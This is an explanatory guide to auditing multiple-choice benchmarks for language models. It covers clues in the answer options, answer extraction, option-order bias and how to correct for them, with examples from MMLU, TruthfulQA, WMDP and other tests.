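| Wagga Wagga | Much less well known than Canberra | Hobart | A state capital smaller than Canberra, so the key isn't the only small city |

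In the weak set, Canberra is the only well-known Australian city, so a model can choose it for that reason alone. In the improved set, Sydney and Melbourne are both better known than Canberra, so picking the most familiar name gives a wrong answer.

A trial on models of different strengths would show whether Hobart is worth keeping. If models that answer wrongly almost never choose it, the item works just as well with three options. Expanding the list to ten would mean adding Brisbane, Perth, Adelaide, Darwin and two smaller towns or foreign capitals. A model that knows which cities are state capitals could reject most of the list from that alone, so the six extra names might add hardly any effective options.

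## Checking whether the options give the answer away

A model could pick Canberra from the weak set of options even with the question about Australia's capital hidden, because it is the only well-known Australian city in the set. A model's *choices-only accuracy* is its score on a whole test with the questions hidden. If the options held no clues, this score would be close to chance.

Language models often score well above chance when they see only the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a baseline that always picks the position where the correct answer appears most often. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. Cao, Pan and colleagues, in *Does Question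 Really Matter?*, also found many models well above chance without the questions. A newer model, GPT-5, scored 55.7% on ARC's school science questions from the options alone in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025).

### How a model can answer a question it can't see

The form of the options can give away the answer. A careful writer may add words such as "usually" to make the correct answer strictly true, which makes it longer and more hedged than the distractors. In questions about myths, the correct answer is often "No", so negation is a clue. Correct answers can also be shorter than wrong ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that correct answers in HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, average 2.3 words, compared with 11.2 for wrong answers.

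Other clues come from comparing the options. In one ARC question, the options for what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

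A model can also infer the question from the options alone. Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Hobart are a much better set than the weak one, but they still suggest a question about Australia's capital. A model that picks Canberra for this reason has used the knowledge the item is meant to test.

The same is true when a model recognises which option is a correct statement. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. Its options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", and someone who knows the Civil Code can recognise the first as the legal phrase without reading the question.

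*Artifacts or Abduction* tested several explanations for the high scores. To check for memorised answers, the researchers showed the question with the correct answer in all four positions, so that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could beat chance. They also left the options blank or removed them. Models beat the baseline only once in these tests, by a small margin. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when given each option separately than when given all four together, so they were probably comparing the options. Llama 2 could sometimes guess the question from the options. In 43 cases on ARC, it generated a question that one of the options answered and then chose the correct option, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.

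Later models guess the question more reliably. Balepur and colleagues had three models answer ARC items from the options alone, and read the reasoning the models wrote before choosing. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it picked the right option and 9% if it picked a wrong one. The models also recalled facts and ruled out false options. They sometimes relied on shallow cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number, but this was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The written reasoning may not show how a model chose, although it passed several checks of whether it fitted the answers.

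### Running the audit

An audit starts by giving a model only the options, without the question, and asking it to pick the best answer. A tester should try several strong models, because a weak one may miss clues that a better one can use. The tester should also shuffle the options, so that a model's preference for one position isn't mistaken for the use of clues in the options.

The next step is to train a classifier on the options alone. Chandak and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it on a benchmark's training set if there was one, and on half of the test set otherwise. They then measured its accuracy on held-out items. The table shows their results, with a correction for guessing in the last column.

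| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA, a larger relative of GPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag, a corrected part of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |

Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers only prompted it, and 41% after they trained it. The prompted score is closer to how a model performs without special preparation, but the trained score better measures the clues in the options. Another classifier might find more clues, so even the trained score is a lower bound. The score also reflects both style and facts that Qwen3-4B already knows. To isolate style, a tester can use a simpler classifier that sees only features such as the length of each option.

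The tester then compares these scores with chance, which depends on how many options each item really has. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of tests of video understanding, counts them because the advertised number is sometimes wrong. Some MMLU-Pro items have fewer than ten options, so the test's true chance level is slightly above 10%. The tester also has to allow for sampling error. On 500 four-option items, the standard error of a blind guesser's score is 1.9 percentage points, so a score of 27% is no evidence that the options contain a clue.

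A model's favourite position can also raise its score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions on part of the Ukrainian exam, which looks like evidence of clues. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the items. If *q*ⱼ is the share of a model's answers in position *j* and *g*ⱼ is the share of keys there, a model that ignores the text of the options should score

Σⱼ *q*ⱼ*g*ⱼ

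For Llama, Ovcharov puts this at 28.7%, so the text contributed about half a point.

The last step is to inspect the items that models get right without the question. Clues may be concentrated in a small part of the test. Given only the options of each Ukrainian item, in eight random orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the key every time for 1,419 items (11.8%). Blind guessing would produce about 0.2 such items. The model never picked the key for another 29.3%. Reviewers can therefore start with the items that models get right most consistently and decide whether to repair or remove them.

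### Repairing and removing items

The car engine item is an example of a good repair. Once the correct answer was also a kitchen appliance, the shortcut led to a wrong answer. Someone has to find the clue before making a repair like this, and relying on a model to both find the clue and fix the item is unreliable. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of the writing faults found in each TruthfulQA item and asked them to fix those faults. The share of items with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced new faults in 56% to 68% of the items.

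Removing items is simpler, but the remaining items can still contain many clues that a different model can use. Ovcharov removed every Ukrainian item that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight option orders. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions. GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the items, scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most weaker models scored little higher than their bias toward certain answer positions predicted.

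The questions had been public since 2024, so the stronger models might have memorised them. Ovcharov checked this by asking models to supply a missing distractor, whose wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini produced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases. But when shown only the options, it was no more likely to pick the correct answer on those items than on others.

GPT-5.6 also scored 95.8% on a sample of the remaining items when it could see the questions. It knows a lot of Ukrainian law, and much of its success without the questions may come from recognising correct legal statements. This is a serious problem if the test is meant to measure whether a model can apply the law to a question, but less so if it is meant to measure whether the model knows the law.

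Rewriting the distractors in the Ukrainian exam overcorrected, lowering choices-only accuracy to 16.8%, well below chance. A score that low means the correct option looks wrong in some systematic way, which a model could learn to exploit.

Changing the format can work better. LEXAM uses options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question, and Ovcharov found that models shown only the options scored at chance on its four-option items. Removing the options and marking free answers by answer matching also solves the problem, but only for questions that make sense without options.

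### Why distractors written by models may make it worse

HellaSwag had the highest choices-only accuracy of the three benchmarks in *Artifacts or Abduction*. People wrote its correct endings, and a model wrote its wrong ones. When correct and wrong options come from different sources, a classifier can learn to tell them apart by style without learning anything about the subject. The researchers recommend producing all the options in the same way.

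MMLU-Pro, which has model-written distractors, fits this pattern. When models see only the answer choices, their accuracy after correcting for chance is 34% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 19% on MMLU, although some of the difference could come from MMLU-Pro's different mix of questions.

Options can give the answer away even when one model writes all of them. YourBench, a system that generates questions and all their options from a document, produced an imitation of MMLU on which Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 61%. This may be because the model takes the correct answer from the document but has to invent the wrong ones, which makes their style different.

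Distractors written by models can have other faults. The automated checks in *BenchMarker* flagged implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items, and distractors that were actually correct in 10% and 22%. In one MMLU-Pro item about the change in an element's atomic number, the keyed answer is "zero" and one of the distractors is "does not change".

Filtering a test can also leave clues that a trained classifier can use. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly to reduce choices-only accuracy, and prompted models do score lower on it. But Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

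### The TruthfulQA case

TruthfulQA began in 2021 as a test of free answers to 817 questions about popular misconceptions. To help with marking, its creators wrote several correct and incorrect reference answers for each question, including many paraphrases. They also made a multiple-choice version with one correct option and usually four or five wrong ones. Once testers began showing all the options together, a model could compare them.

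Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja used two rules to pick answers from the options alone. The first was to eliminate any option that implies another. If one option is "Sydney" and another is "Australia's largest city", neither can be the only correct answer. The second was to pick the odd one out, which alone gave 73% on the 256 questions they studied. For each question, they then guessed among the options left by whichever rule left fewer. In theory, this could reach 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Turner notes that the 79.6% may be slightly too high, because Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in the original form of the first rule. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, it scored 66.6%, above the 60% that GPT-4 had reached at its release with the questions visible.

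TruthfulQA's creators responded in January 2025 with a two-option version, which pairs a correct answer with one wrong answer that states the misconception. They tried to match the two in length and format. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on this version than on the old one. They concluded that the extra options had not helped models much, so the earlier results were probably valid.

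The higher chance level could explain much of that rise. In the know-or-guess model, raising the chance level from 22.4% to 50% adds 28 points to the score of a language model that knows none of the answers, 11 points for one that knows 60% of them, and 3 points for one that knows 90%.

The comparison could also hide the use of clues. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and, on the old version, uses clues to guess right on 45% of the rest, about twice as often as chance. It scores 78% on the old version and 80% on the new one, where it guesses blindly. It would score higher on the old version only if clues made more than half of its guesses right. It would be better to correct both scores for guessing before comparing them. The creators also found that scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which suggests that clues didn't much affect how models ranked, though they could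 still have raised the scores.

The new version had other clues, and Chandak and colleagues' classifier chose the correct option 83% of the time without the question. In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues beat chance using much simpler information. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length and how varied they are. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features, to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

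The regression classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. This isn't directly comparable with the 83%, because the regression judged each answer separately while Chandak and colleagues' classifier could compare two. Negation was the strongest clue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. About 25% of correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of wrong ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since the truthful answer to a question about a myth is often "No".

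The researchers used the same six features to clean the test. For each pair of answers they computed

*b* = Σₖ |βₖ| · |*d*ₖ|

where βₖ is the weight of feature *k* and *d*ₖ is the difference between the two answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the test as a whole, so a pair with a high *b* strongly reinforces the clues. They removed the pair with the highest *b*, refitted the regression and repeated this until it could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. They then put back any pair that didn't bring the clues back.

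The cleaning kept 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the regression's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models stayed similar to their ranking on the full test, with a correlation of 0.915. For random sets of 476 pairs, the average correlation was 0.961, and 8% of these sets changed the ranking more than the cleaning did.

The clues matter more when researchers use TruthfulQA to train truth detectors. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new questions in which the wrong answer had the style of a correct one. On these questions, a detector built on Llama 3.2 3B chose the correct answer 26.7% of the time after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Cleaning significantly helped five of the nine detectors on the new questions but made no significant difference to any of them on ordinary questions.

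The 476 pairs are a better choice than the full set, but they are free of clues only as measured by these six features. The researchers warn that richer features might reveal more clues, so anyone who uses the pairs should still train a classifier on their options.

### Telling a harmful shortcut from a good inference

A clue in the options may not affect a model's score, because a model that can see the question may not use the clue. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different answers. For example, the options "Canberra" and "Sydney" could go with a question about Australia's capital and another about its largest city. A model that ignores the questions and picks the same option both times will get exactly one right.

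They assembled 820 such questions from six collections of commonsense and science questions and gave them to 12 models. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original questions, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. So clues were not the main reason for any model's rank. But if all the models used clues to a similar extent, their original scores would all be too high and their ranking would stay the same.

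BenchMarker, a tool for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, tries to separate harmful shortcuts from legitimate inference in each item. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are given only the options, and they pick an answer and guess the question. If they pick the correct answer but their guess doesn't match the real question, the tool reports a shortcut. If the guess does match, it counts the item as solved in the intended way.

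This makes the problem look much smaller. On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the items without the question, but BenchMarker counted only 6% as shortcuts. Removing the shortcut items from 12 benchmarks didn't change the ranking of ten models, but removing items with several writing faults moved some models by up to two places.

The 6% is probably too low, because TruthfulQA's options are often full sentences that repeat most of the question. A model that sees "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can reconstruct the question even if it then chooses by style. Matching the question shows that the model understood the options, but not that it knew the answer. BenchMarker can also report a shortcut where there is none, when a model recognises a true statement but guesses the wrong question. Its best judge of whether two questions match agreed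 with human labels 82% of the time.

A tester can still use the tool to decide which items to read first. If the guessed question is unrelated to the real one, the options probably need work. If it matches, a person should check whether the options just repeat the question.

### Clues in tests of hazardous knowledge

Clues in the answer options can change the conclusion of a safety test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of several thousand four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons but leave out the most sensitive information. Researchers use WMDP to estimate how much of this knowledge a model has and to check whether *unlearning*, a treatment meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, has worked.

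Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous. Clues in the answer options make low scores harder to interpret. A model with no relevant knowledge should score about 25%, but it may score 35% or 40% if it can use clues, so successful removal of the knowledge can look like a partial failure. Further training meant to recover the removed knowledge could also raise the score by teaching the model to use the clues.

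Several published audits found clues to the answers in WMDP. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time. A small Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. When the researchers left out the question text, the model still chose the correct answer in all 24 orders for 39 of those questions (23%).

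The evidence for the computer-security questions is much weaker. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 21 questions on which an attack on an unlearned model raised its accuracy. The longest option was correct in 11 of them (52%), compared with 1 of 7 other questions (14%). With so few questions, this is only a hint that some of the apparent recovery came from guessing.

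*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful audit. The researchers gave three open models only the options from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the correct answer on 405 questions (32%). If their successes had been independent, that figure would have been only 14%, so the models tended to get the same questions right. The highest-scoring model had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. The researchers set those 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

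They then used both parts to test models they had trained from scratch, with and without text on the relevant topics. The strong filter removed more of this text than the weak one.

| Training data | All items | 405 items answered from the options | 868 remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

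After correction for guessing, the model with the strong filter scores 20% on the full test and 13% on the remaining items. The full test therefore probably understates how well filtering worked.

However, the 405 items also measure knowledge. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with 9 points on the rest. This may be because a model that knows biology is better at recognising the correct statement among four options. The items could also be easier, so that the unfiltered model started from a higher score. In either case, discarding them removes much of the test's ability to detect a difference between the models, so it is better to report both scores.

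Clues in the options matter less when a model already answers nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become saturated, and that WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz more than practical laboratory work. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of danger even if the options contain no clues. To support a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, a tester should also measure the model's accuracy when it sees only the options. If a model treated to remove that knowledge scores 35% both with and without the questions, the 10 points above chance are poor evidence that the treatment failed.

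## Option order, option labels and reading off the model's choice

After writing and checking the options, a tester must order them, label them, and work out which one the model chose. Each step can change the score. A model that tends to choose A does better on the Canberra item when Canberra is option A, and a model that answers "It's the third one" may get no credit even if the third option is correct.

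### Three ways to obtain a choice

In *label scoring*, the prompt contains the question and the labelled options, and ends with "Answer:". A program looks up the model's probability for each letter from A to D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

In *text scoring*, the prompt contains only the question. The program adds each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds that text, so the model never sees the options side by side. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts "Wagga Wagga" at a disadvantage against "Perth" just for being longer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, compare several corrections. A tester can divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters in the option, or measure how much the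 question raises the option's probability:

score = ln *P*(option | question) − ln *P*(option | "Answer:")

The second correction helps when an option has unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub".

The third way is to let the model write a reply, with or without reasoning first, and then extract the chosen letter from it. The extractor can be a second language model or a program that searches for patterns such as "the answer is C".

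These methods can give very different scores for the same model. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, Gu and colleagues measured 93.7% for Llama 3 70B with label scoring and 69.0% with text scoring. They also point to two published scores for Llama 3 8B on that test, 78.6% with label scoring and 60.2% with text scoring, although both were described as "25-shot", meaning that the prompt contained 25 solved examples.

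The better method depends partly on the kind of question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without showing them solved examples. The table shows average accuracy on four of their eight tests.

| Test | Task | Label scoring | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer questions in 57 subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
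| ARC-Challenge | Answer school science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best continuation of a text | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Choose the better way to reach a practical goal | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Text scoring works badly for a question like "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?", because the model can't compare the options. Text scoring also can't handle "None of the above". It works well when the options continue a passage, because language models are first trained to continue text. Solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between the methods but usually didn't close it.

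### Which method suits which model

A *base model* has only learned to continue text, and a weak one may know an answer without being able to connect it with a letter. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested scored close to chance with label scoring but above chance with text scoring. In the same study, OLMo-7B-0424's label score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its text score. A tester who used only label scoring might conclude that the model had suddenly learned many facts, when it had mostly learned to use the format.

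Gu and colleagues therefore run both methods on every base model and report the higher score. This rule is sensible, though it slightly inflates the scores of weak models. For a model that guesses blindly on 1,000 four-option items, the higher of two independent scores is on average about 0.8 percentage points above chance.

*Chat models* have had further training in following instructions and holding conversations. Label scoring is quick and repeatable for them, but the most probable letter isn't always the answer the model would write. Extraction is better if the tester wants to know what answers users would get. Label scoring also needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't reveal. Others reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, as Fei and colleagues found, so an option's letter can be missing from the list.

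*Reasoning models* work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the tester has to let them finish writing and then extract the choice. The probabilities a model assigns to the option letters before it reasons measure only its first guess.

### When the marker misreads the reply

Multiple-choice scoring loses some exactness at the extraction step, because a program that compares letters with the answer key without error may still extract the wrong letter from a reply, or none. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 replies from eight small chat models to MMLU questions and note which option each reply gave. They compared these readings with the results of three automatic methods.

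The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers, and the version used here has 8 billion parameters.

| Method | No format instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label scoring | 0.747 | Not applicable | 0.941 | 0.904 |
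| Pattern matching | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| xFinder | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Another person | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

People had little trouble identifying the chosen option in any of the replies. Automatic methods did well when the tester prescribed a format such as "Answer: C" and worse when models reasoned at length. Pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of replies with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.6% of replies in the fixed format.

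These failures can change the conclusion of an experiment. When answers were extracted by pattern matching, reasoning appeared to make no difference: average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format. When xFinder extracted the answers, reasoning raised accuracy from 58.0% to 60.3%. Pattern matching had hidden this improvement because it missed some of the correct answers.

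xFinder makes mistakes of its own. One model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded no valid answer, but xFinder recorded Africa. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction, and xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. Some of this is a disagreement about rules, since an examiner could reasonably count the final letter and ignore the working. A tester should settle that rule before looking at the results.

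A more serious fault is that an extractor may answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous replies that contained no final choice. For one kind of reply to ARC questions, xFinder still reported a choice 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those choices were correct. More than half of these replies would therefore have been marked correct because xFinder knew the answer. A smaller version of xFinder also invented choices, but only 27.2% of them were correct, which is close to random guessing.

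The eight models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models follow instructions better. But in early trials of *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) still found that their program was marking correct choices wrong because of formatting. Small models and models with extra medical training were the most likely to ignore the required format, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a brief answer.

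The revised program accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. It removes leftover reasoning, ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, looks for phrases such as "the answer is", and tries to skip letters in phrases like "not C". It can still miss a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph. It marks a wrong letter followed by the text of the correct option as wrong, which is another rule a tester could reasonably reverse.

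The simplest precaution is to let the model reason freely and ask for the letter alone on the last line. The tester should also report the share of replies that the program couldn't read. If the other replies were read correctly, the true score lies between the reported score and that score plus the unread share. For the small models that reasoned step by step, this range is 57.6% to 65.8%, which includes xFinder's 60.3%.

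### Why the order of the options matters

*Position bias* is a tendency to pick an option for its place or label rather than its content. It mostly affects questions on which the model is unsure. Suppose a model favours Canberra over Sydney by 55 to 45 on content, and the label A multiplies any option's weight by 1.5. With Canberra as option A, the weights are 82.5 and 45, so the model picks Canberra. With Sydney as option A, they are 55 and 67.5, so it picks Sydney. If the model favoured Canberra by 90 to 10, it would pick Canberra in either order.

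Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed this combination of uncertainty and position preference. They reordered the options in five tests given to GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. For each question, they used the answer key to choose the orders that gave the best and worst results. The gap between best and worst scores ranged from 13 to about 74 percentage points. InstructGPT's score on logical deduction problems ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%, depending on the order.

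No ordinary test would show swings that large, because the order that helps on one question may hurt on another. The gap is closer to a count of the questions where order can change whether the model gets the mark. It was larger on tests where the models made more errors, which fits the explanation. For over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, the models also gave the answer that more than one option could well be right. That is weaker evidence, since a model might give this answer for most questions, order-sensitive or not.

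In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to every MMLU question to the same letter. The table shows the accuracy of two of the 20 models they tested.

| Model | Original order | All keys at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

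Llama gained 15 points when the correct answer was always A and overtook GPT-3.5, which had been 14 points ahead. But averaged over tests with the correct answer at each of the four letters, Llama scores 53.4% and GPT-3.5 scores 67.2%, almost exactly what they scored in the original order. MMLU spreads its correct answers over the four letters, so position bias had hardly affected the original scores.

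The same researchers tested whether the models preferred certain positions in the list or certain letters. Shuffling the letters, so that B could label the first option, barely changed GPT-3.5's bias on MMLU. Most of the bias disappeared when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, so GPT-3.5 mainly preferred certain letters. Some other models still clearly preferred certain positions without letters, so the cause varies between models. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not remove its bias, and neither did asking it to reason step by step.

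### How much of the effect remains

Position bias is still large in open models when a tester reads the choice from the letter probabilities. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, repeating each question in every *rotation* of its options. A rotation moves all the options along by one place and brings the last one to the front, so a full set puts every option under every letter exactly once. On questions with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher with the correct option under the best letter than under the worst. Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and have at most 72 billion parameters.

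The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. More accurate models had much lower flip rates (correlation −0.95). Flips occurred mainly where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. If one picks a question that flipped and one that didn't at random, the gap between those two probabilities is smaller for the flipped question about 85% of the time. This supports the 2023 explanation with direct measurements of uncertainty, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka didn't have for GPT-4.

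There is also a simple limit on how much order can matter for a strong model. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with *K* options and an average accuracy of *p* over the rotations,

flip rate ≤ *K*(1 − *p*)

A model with 97% accuracy on four-option items can flip on at most 12% of them.

Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice tests on the leading models of 2025 once with the answer options in their original order and twice with them in random orders. The clearest result for these models comes from M-ARC, a set of 100 unusual medical questions, where the researchers also repeated the test without changing the order. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to the order.

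| Model | Range of scores with shuffling | Range of scores in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

The fixed-order range shows how much scores vary because the models sample their answers at random. Shuffling clearly increased this variation for Grok 4. For the other two models, the columns differ by two or three questions, which is too small a difference to establish an effect.

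Option order can change individual answers while barely changing the overall result. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social groups, where one of the three options was "unknown". Using one fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the order determined whether the model chose "unknown" or a specific answer. A tester interested in particular questions would therefore need all three rotations.

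The newest evidence comes from *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests models on the related task of choosing the best of several candidate answers to questions about videos. The small model Phi-3.5 chose option A 4.25 points too often and option F 7.51 points too rarely. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse, showed no clear preference for the first option but still chose the last ones slightly too rarely. On current evidence, position bias usually changes the strongest models' scores by a few points at most when correct answers are well spread across the option positions, but in small models it can still determine a ranking.

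### A worked example

Consider a model that knows 60% of the answers and picks A whenever it doesn't know. If A is the key in a share *g* of the items, and equally often among the items the model knows and those it doesn't, its expected score is

0.6 + 0.4*g*

A model that can answer 60% of four-option items and picks A on the rest would score 70% if A is correct in a quarter of the items, 76% if A is correct in 40%, and 64% if A is correct in 10%. The standard correction for guessing turns these scores into 60%, 68% and 52%. Only the 60% is right, because the correction works only when a guess succeeds a quarter of the time.

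If each question is asked in all four rotations, the model gets the items it knows right every time. On each of the others, it answers A four times, and the correct answer is at A in only one rotation, so it gets one answer in four right. Its average score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%, wherever the correct answers were originally placed. If an item earns credit only when all four answers are correct, the model scores 60%, which is the share of items it knows.

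The rotations also reveal the bias without the answer key. Ok and colleagues show that the unevenness of a model's letters over all rotations is the product of two quantities:

spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

The spread and the skew are both standard deviations of the letters' shares of answers. The spread covers all of the model's answers. The skew covers only its answers to items that flip, because an item with a stable choice uses each letter once and can't make the shares uneven. The model in the example flips on 40% of the items and always answers A on those, which gives a skew of 0.433. Multiplying the skew by the 40% flip rate gives 0.173. Calculating the spread directly gives the same result, since the model's answers are 55% A and 15% each for B, C and D, and the standard deviation of those shares is 0.173.

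A second model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would have nearly the same flip rate but almost no skew. Reporting the two numbers separately lets a tester see whether a model is only uncertain or also favours one letter.

### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the main remedies on a test of 500 four-option items, using the model that picks A when unsure. The last column gives the main problem each remedy leaves unsolved.

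| Remedy | Questions asked | Expected score | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced keys | 500 | 70% | Luck in which items have the key at A |
| Random order | 500 | 70% | Slightly more luck |
| Statistical removal | 575 | About 70% | Many answers still depend on the order |
| All rotations, averaged | 2,000 | 70% | Lucky guesses still count |
| All permutations, averaged | 12,000 | 70% | Lucky guesses still count |
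| All rotations, credit only if all are correct | 2,000 | 60% | One slip costs the whole item |

**Balanced keys** put the correct answer under each letter equally often. This takes little effort and is especially important when a model writes the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that question-writing models distribute correct answers unevenly. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C, while nearly all used D too rarely. A designer can let the model write the options and have a program assign their positions. Any solved examples in the prompt also need balanced keys, since Zheng and colleagues found that examples can change which letter a model prefers.

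**Random order** balances the keys only on average. In the worked example, it would typically move the score about 1.2 points away from 70%. With exactly balanced keys, the typical difference is still just under 1 point, because A may be the key in more or less than a quarter of the items the model doesn't know. All models in a comparison should get the same random orders. Some options also have to stay in place. "All of the above" belongs at the end, and "Both A and B" becomes wrong or meaningless if the options move.

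Testing **all rotations** of the options multiplies the number of prompts by the number of options. Testing **all permutations** multiplies it by the factorial of that number, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and over 3.6 million for ten. Permutations also change which options are next to each other, while rotations mostly don't. For long lists, only a handful of random orders is practical. Extra orders only remove error caused by option order, so they don't replace extra questions.

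Another way to combine the answers is to take a majority vote over several orders. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of answering questions from research papers, a system that scored 84% chose D for 22 of 50 questions. If it had no preference for any letter and the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, a count this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Its developers then asked each development question in three orders and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers were corrected. In the worked example, a vote over all four rotations wouldn't help, because the model picks each option once and the vote is tied.

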